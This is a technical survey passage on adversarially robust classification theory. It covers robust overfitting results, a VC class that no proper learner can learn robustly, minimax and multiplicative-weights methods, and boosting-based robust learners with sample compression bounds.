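Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed for a guarantee that must hold for every distribution. This is compatible with the result for the Gaussian model, where robustness requires √n examples, because such a guarantee already requires more than that for linear classifiers, a number proportional to n.

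### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also reduce robustness. In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling or levels off as training continues, much as it does for boosted trees on the letter-recognition data. Rice and colleagues found that under adversarial training, robust error on the test data falls and then rises, while robust loss on the training data keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the lowest robust test error came shortly after the first planned reduction in step size, about halfway through training.

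| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

All these errors were measured under PGD attack. The same thing happened when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited. With this limit, the robust error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose from 63.0% to 94.8%.

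The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the model that had the lowest robust error during training. Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress at the time. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

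Choosing the stopping point on the test set could make these results look better than they are. To check, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point in training where that error was lowest, so the bias was small.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Penalties on large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images gave final robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2% on the smaller network. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost robustness late in training. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, reduced the lowest robust error to 40.2%. This fits the view that robust training lacks enough data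 but does not explain why the robust error rises so late in training.

These figures are from 2020. Crawford and colleagues reported a somewhat better robust accuracy of 61.6% in 2026, although a direct comparison is uncertain because the networks and attacks differ.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Better attacks and more data might fix the failures described so far, but they are not enough for some classes. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 and perturbation sets for which no proper learner, including RERM, succeeds, even in the realizable setting.

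A small variant of their construction shows why. It has four points, A, B, C and D, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each of the six pairs of points, named AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Classifier AB outputs −1 at one perturbation of A and one perturbation of B, and +1 everywhere else. The other five follow the same rule for their own pairs. Each of these perturbations is private, meaning that only one classifier errs there. U(A) therefore contains three private perturbations, one each for AB, AC and AD.

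All six classifiers label the four unperturbed points correctly, so they have the same clean error. Each has a robust error only at the two points in its name.

Suppose that the data lie on two of the four points, with equal probability, and that the learner does not know which two. The problem is realizable. If the data lie on A and B, for example, classifier CD has zero robust error. A learner that has seen only A can rule out AB, AC and AD. The remaining classifiers, BC, BD and CD, all have zero robust error on the sample, but if the other point is B, BC and BD fail there.

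The learner cannot avoid this by choosing more cleverly. The other point could be B, C or D, and each of the three remaining classifiers fails at two of these. If the three points are equally likely, each of these classifiers fails at the other point with probability 2/3. Failing there gives a robust error of 1/2, so the average robust error is 1/3. Choosing AB, AC or AD would be worse, since each fails at A.

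A stronger attack would not help either, because the learner already has all the perturbations at which each classifier errs and lacks only information about where the data lie.

### Why the VC dimension is only 1

A class has a VC dimension of at least 2 only if its members can label some pair of inputs in all four ways. No pair of inputs allows this here:

- If all six classifiers answer +1 at one of the inputs, as they do at A itself, that input never receives the label −1.
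- If both inputs are private perturbations of the same classifier, that classifier answers −1 at both and the others answer +1 at both. No classifier gives the two inputs different labels.
- If the inputs are private perturbations of two different classifiers, no classifier answers −1 at both.

A single private perturbation does receive both labels, so the VC dimension is exactly 1.

Robust mistakes on A and B occur in all four possible patterns, although the VC dimension is 1. Classifier AB makes a robust mistake at both points, AC only at A, BC only at B, and CD at neither. RERM relies on every classifier in the class having a robust error on the sample close to its robust error on new data. The number of examples that guarantees this depends on how much the pattern of robust mistakes can vary across the class, which the ordinary VC dimension does not limit.

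### From four points to any amount of data

With four points, a slightly larger sample solves the problem, because the learner soon sees both points that carry data. Montasser and colleagues therefore make the construction grow with the sample size m. They take 3m points and, for every choice of m of them, include one classifier that fails at those m points. The data are spread evenly over 2m of the points.

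A learner with m examples sees at most m different points. If it sees m, then half of the 2m unseen points carry data, but the learner does not know which half. Its classifier must fail at m points. Even if these are all unseen, on average m/2 of them carry data. That is a quarter of the 2m points with data, so the average robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues deduce that for at least one placement of the data, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

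A single class can cover every sample size by placing a separate copy of the construction for each m on its own group of points. Classifiers from one group output −1 at the original points of all the other groups, so they are no use there. The VC dimension stays at most 1. A proper learner given m examples fails on some distribution over the group built for m. It would succeed on any one of these distributions with enough examples, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

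The construction is artificial, since the classifiers err at isolated points, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any standard neural network class has the same problem. The construction also needs perturbation sets of unlimited size. When each set has at most k members, a single run of RERM needs roughly d·log k examples divided by the permitted error, according to a bound cited in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026). An adversary who changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight whole brightness steps has at most 17 choices for each number, so log k is about 8,700. Proper learning is then possible in principle, but the guarantee may require thousands of times more data than ordinary learning.

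Montasser calls the theorem a theoretical counterpart of the overfitting on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't establish the cause of that overfitting, because other causes can produce the same gap. In the Gaussian model, for instance, the learner that averages its examples is proper, because it outputs a linear classifier, yet it becomes robust with enough data.

### Why a vote succeeds

A majority vote over all six classifiers in the four-point example is always correct. At a private perturbation, one classifier outputs −1 and the other five output +1. Everywhere else, all six output +1. Even a learner given only A can take a majority vote among BC, BD and CD, at least two of which are correct at every perturbation. The vote is improper because none of the six classifiers outputs +1 everywhere.

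Voting helps because it changes what the adversary has to achieve. If the learner picks one of the six at random and the adversary knows which, the adversary can make it fail at A half the time, since three of the six have a private perturbation there. To defeat the vote, the adversary has to find a single perturbation that fools most of the classifiers at once, and any one perturbation of A fools at most one of the six:

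average over h of max{ 1[ h(z) ≠ +1 ] : z in U(A) } = 1/2

max{ average over h of 1[ h(z) ≠ +1 ] : z in U(A) } = 1/6

Montasser (2026) applies the same exchange of average and maximum to classifiers that RERM produces from different random samples. In the realizable setting, taking each classifier's maximum error over the perturbations of an example, then averaging over classifiers and data, gives a value that can stay above a fixed level however large the samples are. Averaging over classifiers before taking the maximum gives a value that falls towards zero for every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that every such class is robustly learnable by an improper learner, which they built with boosting.

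When proper learning fails in this way, searching harder within the class cannot help, because RERM already finds a classifier with zero robust error on the sample. The learner has to output a vote of classifiers instead, and these must fail on different perturbations. The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues combined did not meet this condition, because one perturbation fooled most of them.

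## Worst-case training solved as a series of average-case problems

A vote among classifiers can withstand an adversary if the classifiers fail on different perturbations, and ordinary training can produce such classifiers. The learner draws perturbations at random from some distribution and trains a classifier to do well on average. It then shifts the distribution towards the perturbations where that classifier failed and trains another. Each round is an average-case problem, like learning from noisy inputs, but the classifiers together can solve the worst-case problem.

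### Three classifiers and three perturbations

Suppose an input has the label +1 and its perturbation set contains only z₁, z₂ and z₃. The learner has three classifiers, each of which errs at one of these points. In the table, 1 means an error and 0 means a correct answer.

| Perturbation | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Random choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
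| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

An adversary who knows which of the three classifiers the learner uses can always make it fail, so each classifier alone has a worst-case error of 1. If the learner picks one at random after the adversary has chosen a perturbation, every perturbation succeeds with probability 1/3. The majority vote is always right because two of the three classifiers are right at every point.

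The first three columns of numbers define a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player loses the other gains. The learner picks a column, the adversary picks a row, and the entry is the learner's loss. If each must pick a single option, the learner loses 1 when it goes first and 0 when it goes second.

### The minimax theorem

The order stops mattering once both players may randomise. Let Q be the learner's distribution over classifiers and P the adversary's distribution over perturbations, and write M(z, h) = 1 if h errs at z and 0 otherwise. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

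min over Q of max over z of Σₕ Q(h) M(z, h) = max over P of min over h of Σ_z P(z) M(z, h)

The common value v, called the value of the game, is 1/3 in the example. The learner can hold the loss to 1/3 by choosing uniformly, and the adversary can force a loss of 1/3 by doing the same.

The left side is the worst-case problem, in which the learner chooses a mixture first and the adversary responds with the most damaging perturbation. On the right, the adversary first chooses a noise distribution P, and the learner needs only one classifier with a low average error under P. Finding that classifier is ordinary training on randomly perturbed data. By the theorem, if every noise distribution has some classifier with an average error of at most v, then a single mixture has an error of at most v at every perturbation.

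### Adjusting the noise after each round

The theorem does not tell the learner how to find the mixture. The multiplicative-weights method does, by playing the game repeatedly. Suppose that there are k perturbations, each with a starting weight of 1. In every round t:

1. Divide the weights by their total to get a distribution Pₜ.
2. Find the classifier hₜ with the lowest average error under Pₜ.
3. Multiply the weight of every perturbation at which hₜ errs by 1 + η, where η is a fixed step size, and leave the other weights alone.

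After T rounds, the learner's mixture gives each of h₁, …, h_T the same probability.

In the example with η = 1, the three classifiers tie in the first round, so suppose the learner takes h₁. The weight of z₁ doubles, and the distribution becomes 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. Now h₂ and h₃ each have an average error of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for h₁. If the learner takes h₂, the distribution becomes 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, and h₃ is the best choice, with an error of 0.2. After the third round, all the weights are equal again, and the learner has exactly the three classifiers it needs.

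Two facts explain why this works in general. The first concerns the weights. With a suitable step size, the adversary's average gain over T rounds is nearly as high as if it had played the best single perturbation throughout, and the shortfall is at most √(2 ln k / T). The second is that hₜ is the best reply to Pₜ, so its average error is at most v. Together they give, for every perturbation z,

share of h₁, …, h_T that err at z ≤ average over t of the error of hₜ under Pₜ + √(2 ln k / T) ≤ v + √(2 ln k / T)

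In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale trace the method to game theory in the early 1950s. Researchers in several fields later rediscovered it. The survey treats AdaBoost and several algorithms for linear programming as instances of the same method.

### Boosting as play in a game

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) used multiplicative weights to give a short proof of the minimax theorem and then derived a boosting algorithm from the same game. In boosting, the rows are training examples instead of perturbations. The weak learner replaces step 2, and reweighting the examples replaces step 3.

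α-Boost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by exp(2α) relative to correctly classified ones. This is step 3 with 1 + η = exp(2α), which is about 1.28 for α = 1/8.

If the weak learner has edge γ, every average error is at most ½ − γ. By the inequality above, the share of classifiers that are wrong on any given example is then at most ½ − γ + √(2 ln k / T), which is below one half once T exceeds 2 ln k / γ². On each example, more than half of the classifiers are then right, so their majority vote makes no mistakes.

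Only this last step, replacing the random mixture of classifiers with its majority vote, needs the error to be below one half. The minimax theorem and the weight update, which produce the mixture, work for any value of v. The vote helps only if the majority is right. Suppose each of three classifiers is right at a different one of three perturbations and wrong at the other two. A classifier chosen uniformly at random has an error of 2/3 at every perturbation, while the majority vote is wrong at all three.

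For robustness, the list can contain every perturbation of every training example. If, for every weighting of this longer list, some classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, then enough rounds of boosting produce a vote with zero robust error on the training sample. When that weighted error is at most 1/3, the bound guarantees a correct vote on all k entries in the list after 72 ln k rounds, or 498 rounds for 1,000 entries.

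A single pair of examples can make the condition fail. Suppose an input labelled +1 and another labelled −1 can both be perturbed into the same input z. If the adversary puts half the weight on z with the label +1 and half on z with the label −1, every classifier has an error of exactly one half.

### Chen and colleagues' approximate oracle

In practice, nobody can solve the averaged problem exactly for a neural network. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, prove that an approximate solution is enough for an approximate worst-case guarantee. They consider k loss functions L₁, …, L_k with values between 0 and 1. Each might measure a classifier's loss under one kind of corruption. The target is the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution x:

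τ = min over x of max over i of Lᵢ(x)

They assume access to an oracle, a procedure that they can call without knowing how it works. Given any distribution over the losses, an α-approximate oracle returns a solution whose average loss is at most α times the lowest possible one. The algorithm is the loop above, except that it multiplies each weight by exp(ηLᵢ(xₜ)) so that it can handle losses between 0 and 1. With η = √(ln k / (2T)), the resulting mixture satisfies

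expected loss under every Lᵢ ≤ ατ + √(2 ln k / T)

The proof uses the same two facts as before, and the factor α enters where the oracle replaces the best reply. Reaching an excess of at most 0.05 takes about 1,110 rounds for four losses and about 11,050 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of losses, but it quadruples when the target excess is halved.

The guarantee can be empty when it is stated in terms of τ. In the three-classifier game, τ is 1 because each classifier on its own has a worst-case error of 1. However, an appendix proves the same bound with τ replaced by the lowest worst-case loss of any mixture, which is 1/3 in that game.

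The factor α matters if the learner uses a majority vote over the mixture. If the best mixture has an error of 0.3 and α = 2, the guarantee is an error of about 0.6, so the vote may be wrong everywhere. If the best error is zero, a multiplicative guarantee requires the oracle to be exact. Chen and colleagues note that their results also hold for an oracle with a fixed additive error, which is more realistic in that case.

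### Why a mixture is easier to find than one solution

The output is a distribution over solutions, and Chen and colleagues prove that finding one good solution to replace it is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle. Their proof uses the set-packing problem of finding s sets in a given collection, no two of which share an element. Each of the k elements gets its own loss function. They choose the losses so that s disjoint sets have a loss below 3/k under every function, while any other choice has a loss of at least 4/k under at least one. Finding a single solution within 1/k of the optimum would therefore solve set packing.

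The construction also includes k decoy solutions, each with a loss of 1 under one function and 0 under all the others. For any distribution over the functions, the decoy for the least likely function has the lowest average loss. The oracle is therefore easy to compute, but its answers give no information about which sets are disjoint. Choosing a decoy uniformly at random gives an expected loss of 1/k under every function, which is lower than the worst-case loss of any single solution. The decoys form a k-by-k version of the three-classifier game.

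This hardness applies when the answer must stay within the original set of solutions. If the loss is convex in the prediction (the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses), the learner can average the predictions of all T classifiers and keep the mixture's guarantee. This works for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks. When the loss counts mistakes, it isn't convex, and a majority vote is the natural substitute. The vote is wrong at a perturbation only if at least half of the classifiers are, so its robust error is at most twice the mixture's expected loss.

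*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) addresses the closely related problem of finding one classifier that does well on several data distributions. It proves that turning a randomised solution into a deterministic one is computationally hard, even if the learner knows the distributions and can minimise ordinary training error efficiently. The difficulty is in deciding which label to give each point, and it disappears when all the distributions agree on the labels. Distributions of perturbed inputs agree if no perturbed version of a +1 input is also a perturbed version of a −1 input.

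### The experiment on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They used four sets of corruptions, each containing the original images and three altered versions. One set changed the background, one shrank the digits, one added random noise to each pixel, and one mixed the three kinds. Each method produced 50 networks.

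The table gives the loss under the worst corruption in the set, averaged over ten runs. Every column except the last uses the expected loss of a network drawn at random from the 50. For comparison, giving every digit a probability of 10% would produce a loss of 2.30.

| Corruption set | Best single corruption | Fixed equal mix | Adaptive, sampled | Adaptive, weighted | Adaptive, weighted, predictions averaged |
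|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 8.85 | 2.06 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 7.19 | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel noise | 1.82 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 8.75 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The fairest comparison is between the fixed equal mix and the adaptive, sampled method, because both apply one randomly drawn corruption to each training image and differ only in whether the probabilities change between rounds. Adapting the probabilities reduced the loss by 33% on backgrounds, 15% on shrinking and 7% on the mixed set, but by only about 1% on pixel noise. A network trained on just one kind of pixel noise already did fairly well on the other kinds, so there was little to gain from reweighting them. The weighted method trains on all four versions of every image and weights their losses, which removes the randomness of sampling.

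Alternating between networks that had each trained on one corruption gave a loss of 28.35 on backgrounds, worse than any other method. Differences between members are therefore not enough to make a mixture robust; each member must also do reasonably well on the current mix of corruptions.

Averaging the predictions improved results much more than adapting the weights did. However, Chen and colleagues report the averaged figure only for the weighted adaptive method, so it is unclear how much averaging would have helped the fixed mix. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the experiment tests the procedure and not the bound.

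The adversary in this experiment is weak because it picks one corruption for the whole dataset, whereas the adversary in the definition of robust error picks a separate perturbation for each image.

### An adversary who chooses for each input

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) had already analysed the stronger adversary. Each input has at most k corrupted versions, the learner is given all of them, and the adversary chooses one after seeing the input. The algorithm keeps a separate distribution over the k versions of each training example. In every round, an oracle for ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) finds the classifier with the lowest average error on the weighted, corrupted sample. The algorithm then increases the weights of the versions it misclassified, as in step 3.

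Unlike in boosting, the total weight of each example stays fixed, which makes the method less sensitive to a conflicting pair of examples that share a corrupted version. In a sample of 1,000, one such pair adds at least 1/1,000 to the loss, but the adversary cannot concentrate weight on it to force an error of one half. Feige and colleagues also study a learner who knows the distribution of inputs and may use any function as a classifier. Against this learner, the adversary's best strategy is to match as many conflicting pairs as possible.

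For a training sample S, Feige and colleagues guarantee a mixture within ε of the lowest achievable loss on the sample after

T ≥ 4|S| ln k / ε²

rounds. With 1,000 examples, ten versions of each and ε = 0.1, that is about 921,000 calls to the oracle. The factor |S| is what the bound of Chen and colleagues would also give, because an adversary who chooses separately for each example has k^|S| combined options, and the logarithm of that number is |S| ln k. It appears to be avoidable. Each example has its own weights, so the multiplicative-weights bound applies to each one separately, and averaging these bounds over the sample gives the same guarantee after 4 ln k / ε² rounds, or about 921.

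A good mixture on the sample must also work on new inputs. For a finite class H, Feige and colleagues require about log(|H|/δ) / ε⁴ examples, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, replace this with a bound that also covers infinite classes of VC dimension d:

number of examples of the order of ( k log(k) · d + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

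Attias and colleagues obtain the factor k log k by splitting the task into k learning problems, one for the first version of every input, one for the second, and so on. Each has a VC dimension of at most d, and taking the worst of the k answers gives a class with a dimension below 2k log(3k) · d. They also extend the algorithm and the bounds to problems with more than two labels and to predicting numbers.

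The new bound has a better dependence on ε, but it grows slightly faster than linearly in k, which does not appear in the older bound. The older bound can therefore be smaller when the class is finite and there are many perturbations.

Solving the game does not guarantee generalisation. If some classifier in H has no robust error on the training sample and the oracle is exact, the oracle must return such a classifier in the first round, because all the starting weights are positive. This is RERM on the sample, and the earlier construction with private perturbations shows that the returned classifier can still fail on new inputs. Repeated rounds are useful when no classifier in H handles every perturbation or when the oracle is only a weak learner.

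### How long the list can be

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of k, but each round requires examining and reweighting every entry on the list. This is easy for four corruptions but impossible for the 17^3,072 possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) shows that a learner can achieve robustness with O(log²|U|) calls to an ordinary, non-robust learner, where U is the set of possible perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 perturbations, log²|U| is about 76 million. The number of training examples needed does not depend on |U|. Some perturbation sets require a number of calls proportional to log|U|, even if the learner knows the set.

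Chen and colleagues extend their method to infinite sets by replacing the list of weights with a numerical parameter that the adversary adjusts by gradient steps. The parameters must form a convex set and the loss must be concave in them, so that following the slope leads to the worst case. A classifier's errors are not concave in its input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set up a similar game for neural networks in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, but instead of a complete list of perturbations they need a sampler to generate damaging ones.

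### How good the oracle must be

The algorithm of Feige and colleagues needs only an ordinary ERM oracle. An RERM oracle would be a stronger requirement, because it would have to solve the worst-case problem for single classifiers. Montasser extends the algorithm to infinite classes of finite VC dimension, still using only an ordinary ERM oracle, and contrasts this with a 2022 guarantee by Attias and colleagues that relies on RERM.

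The averaged problem can become harder in later rounds, because the weights move towards the perturbations that earlier classifiers got wrong. Good performance on lightly perturbed data in the first round therefore does not guarantee good performance later. Chen and colleagues assume that neural-network training is an α-approximate oracle for every mix of perturbations, and acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

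A learner can partly check this assumption. The first half of the earlier inequality holds for any classifiers the oracle returns, so the measured average errors limit the worst-case error on the list. If these errors average 0.3 on a list of 1,000 entries, the majority vote is right on the whole list after 346 rounds. With a short list, the learner can also test the final vote directly. If a poor oracle makes the method fail, the failure will be visible on the training sample.

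### Training on one fixed noise distribution

Training on fixed random noise, such as Gaussian noise of a set strength, amounts to a single round of the procedure. This training can miss a damaging perturbation that the noise rarely produces. If a classifier errs on one of 1,000 equally likely perturbations, its average error is 0.1% but its worst-case error is 100%. Under a fixed distribution, that perturbation's share stays at 1/1,000 throughout training. Under the full procedure with η = 0.5, its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other 999 after 18 rounds in which it alone causes errors.

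Chen and colleagues found that their weights converged to nearly the same mix in every run. Someone who knew this mix in advance could have used it as a fixed training distribution from the start, and might have done almost as well.

But knowing the worst distribution is not always enough. In the three-classifier game, the worst distribution is uniform, and all three classifiers do equally well against it. An oracle that always breaks ties the same way would return h₁ in every round, and a vote among copies of h₁ still fails at z₁. Changing the weights after each round makes h₁ a worse choice than h₂ or h₃, so the oracle returns a classifier that fails somewhere else.

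## Boosting a learner that is robust on more than half of the data

Boosting can produce a robust vote by reweighting either the training examples or the individual perturbed inputs. Reweighting the examples requires the weak learner to meet a stricter condition.

### Two conditions on the weak learner

Suppose the training sample has m examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let γ be a fixed edge above zero. Condition A concerns robust error. For every weighting D of the examples, the learner must return a classifier h with

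Σᵢ D(i) · max{ 1[ h(z) ≠ yᵢ ] : z in U(xᵢ) } ≤ ½ − γ

A learner that meets this condition is a robust weak learner. Condition B concerns ordinary error on perturbed inputs. For every weighting P of the pairs (i, z), where z is a point in U(xᵢ), the learner must return a classifier h with

Σ P(i, z) · 1[ h(z) ≠ yᵢ ] ≤ ½ − γ

Condition A implies condition B. Given a weighting P of the pairs, let D(i) be the total weight of the pairs that belong to example i. A learner that meets condition A returns a classifier whose robust error under D is at most ½ − γ. If this classifier is wrong at a pair (i, z), it makes a robust mistake on example i. The pairs it gets wrong therefore weigh no more than the examples on which it makes robust mistakes, so its ordinary error under P is also at most ½ − γ.

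The converse is false, as the three-classifier game from the previous section shows. The game has one training example with three perturbations, and each classifier errs at a different one. Under any weighting, at least one perturbation has weight at most 1/3, and the classifier that errs there has error at most 1/3. Condition B therefore holds with γ = 1/6. But every classifier makes a robust mistake on the only example, so the robust error is always 1 and condition A fails.

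The minimax theorem explains the difference. Suppose the list of pairs is finite and the learner always returns the best classifier in H. Then condition A holds exactly when there is a mixture of classifiers such that, for every example, a majority of the mixture is right on the whole perturbation set. Condition B requires a majority to be right at each perturbation separately, and the classifiers in that majority can change from one perturbation to the next.

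A vote over H can be robust on the sample only if condition B holds for some γ. If a vote of T classifiers, with T odd, is right at every pair, then at most (T − 1)/2 of them err at any one pair. So under any weighting of the pairs, at least one of the T classifiers has an error of at most ½ − 1/(2T).

### Running α-Boost on robust error

The first section's version of α-Boost, which counts robust mistakes, can use any learner that meets condition A. The proof that the training error falls depends only on which examples each classifier gets wrong and on their weights, so it also works for robust mistakes.

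Suppose every classifier has a weighted robust error of at most 1/3. Montasser and colleagues use the following bound, which holds for every training example after T rounds:

share of h₁, …, h_T that are robustly right ≥ 2/3 − (2/3)α − ln m / (2αT)

With α = 1/8, the first two terms come to 7/12. The last term is below 1/12 once T exceeds 48 ln m, and the share is then above one half. For 1,000 examples, this takes 332 rounds. (The direct calculation in the first section gave about 200, because this bound is slightly looser.)

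A classifier that is robustly correct on an example is correct on every perturbation of that example. The same majority of classifiers therefore votes for the correct label wherever the adversary moves the input, so the majority vote has zero robust error on the sample.

Being robust on exactly half of the data is not enough for boosting. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* describes a class for which a learner that ignores the training data has zero clean error and is robust on half of the data on average, but no learner can guarantee a robust error below one half.

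### Why the vote works on new data

In the realizable setting, RERM on the whole sample trivially meets condition A on that sample, but boosting then only returns copies of RERM's classifier, which may fail on new data. Boosting helps when the weak learner can meet the condition from only a few examples, because the final vote depends on a small part of the sample.

Montasser and colleagues use this fact in a sample compression argument. Suppose that q of the m training examples, in a particular order, are enough to reconstruct the vote. For any q positions chosen in advance, the vote reconstructed from the examples there does not depend on the other m − q examples, so those serve as fresh test data. If that vote's true robust error is above ε, it is robustly correct on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−q).

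There are m^q ways to choose the positions in order. The probability that any choice gives a vote that looks perfect on the sample but has a robust error above ε is therefore at most m^q (1 − ε)^(m−q). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a vote with no robust mistakes on the sample has

robust error ≤ ( q ln m + ln(1/δ) ) / (m − q)

For example, if 100 of 10,000 training examples determine the vote, the vote's robust error is at most 9.4% with 99% confidence. If 200 examples determine it, the bound is about 19%.

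This bound does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets or directly on the richness of H, because the argument covers only the votes that a few training examples can produce.

For α-Boost, suppose the weak learner needs m₀ examples to reach a robust error of 1/3, and fails with probability at most 1/3, in which case the algorithm calls it again. Each classifier in the final vote comes from m₀ examples, so the vote depends on q = m₀T examples. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* restates the resulting lemma from the 2019 paper. To reach a robust error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

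number of examples of the order of (m₀/ε) log²(m₀/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

calls to the weak learner of the order of log m · ( log(1/δ) + log log m )

The logarithm is squared because the number of rounds grows with log m and the compression bound multiplies that number by ln m. With m₀ = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formulas in the proof require about 13 million examples and 788 rounds, with at most 12 calls per round. These are worst-case figures, and the number of examples depends far more on m₀ than the number of calls does.

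### Meeting condition B when condition A fails

For some classes, no proper learner can meet condition A from a limited number of examples. A variant of the construction with private perturbations shows this using 1,000 points, all labelled +1. For every choice of 100 of them, the class contains a classifier that is robust at those 100 and errs at one private perturbation of each of the other 900. The data are spread evenly over 100 of the 1,000 points, and the learner is not given the list of those 100.

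After seeing ten of these points, the learner can choose a classifier that is robust at all ten. It is also robust at 90 other points, but on average only about eight of those carry data, so its robust error averages about 82%.

Condition B is much easier to meet here. Each private perturbation fools only one classifier, so under any weighting of the pairs, the errors of all the classifiers add up to at most 1. Therefore, among any four different classifiers, at least one has an error of at most 1/4.

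Montasser and colleagues' 2019 learner uses this approach for every class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, the learner works as follows.

1. Choose a subset size n, proportional to d, that is large enough for ordinary learning to reach an error below 1/3. Run RERM on every subset of n training examples and collect the resulting classifiers in a pool.
2. Add every perturbation of every training example to the data, with that example's label. The list of perturbed inputs may now be infinite.
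3. Group the perturbed inputs so that each classifier in the pool is either right on a whole group or wrong on all of it. Keep one input from each group, which makes the list finite.
4. Run α-Boost on this list, choosing each round's classifier from the pool, until at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every entry.
5. Keep a number of the chosen classifiers proportional to d* and output their majority vote.

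Step 4 works only if the pool meets condition B, so for every weighting of the list, some classifier in the pool must have a weighted error below 1/3. To prove that one does, we consider drawing n entries from the weighted list. The number n is large enough for ordinary learning, so in at least one possible draw, every classifier in H that is right on all n entries has a weighted error below 1/3.

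Each of these entries is a perturbation of some training example. Those training examples, with others added if necessary to make n, form a subset on which Step 1 ran RERM. The resulting classifier is correct on every perturbation of every example in that subset. It is therefore correct on the n drawn entries, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

The proof uses RERM's robustness only on the examples in its subset. For all other examples, it relies on ordinary learning theory, which covers average error on a fixed distribution. The proof therefore does not depend on RERM's robustness carrying over to new data, which the 2019 impossibility theorem rules out in general.

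### Where the dual VC dimension enters

The dual VC dimension first matters in step 3, where it limits the number of groups. Each perturbed input produces a pattern of right and wrong answers across the pool, and the number of possible patterns grows roughly as the pool size to the power d*. Since the pool has about m^d classifiers, the list can have about m^(d·d*) entries.

It also determines how many classifiers the final vote needs in step 5. In a random sample of votes, of a size proportional to d*, the share of correct votes differs from the share in the full set by less than 1/18 at every input simultaneously. A share of at least 5/9 in the full set therefore stays above one half in the sample.

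The final vote depends on about d·d* training examples, n for each classifier. With the compression bound, this gives

number of examples of the order of (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

Without step 5, the number of classifiers would equal the number of boosting rounds, and the bound would have an extra factor of about d and another logarithm. For classes where d* reaches its maximum of 2^(d+1) − 1, the bound grows exponentially with d. If d = 10, d* is 2,047 and d·d* is 20,470. Montasser's 2026 bounds, discussed in a later section, remove this exponential growth.

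The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. For half-planes, d = 3 and d* = 2. If subsets of three examples were enough, step 1 would run RERM about 166 million times on 1,000 training examples. The boundary lines of the resulting half-planes could divide the plane into as many as 1.4 × 10¹⁶ regions, each of which could add an entry to the list. Step 4 would need only about 1,800 rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but each round would update every weight. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not be practical.

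The learner needs fewer examples when each perturbation set has at most k members. The list then has at most mk entries, so step 3 is unnecessary, and the number of examples grows roughly as d·log k. This improved on the k log k in the earlier bound of Attias and colleagues. Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could match the new bound. The 2022 bound for a single run of RERM, mentioned earlier, shows that one can in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors.

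Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are robust. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to determine which is correct, even if H contains every possible classifier.

### From the agnostic to the realizable setting

In the agnostic setting, every classifier in H may make some robust mistakes, so RERM may not be able to fit the whole sample. Montasser and colleagues adapt a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) developed for non-robust learning, which sets aside as few examples as possible and boosts on the rest.

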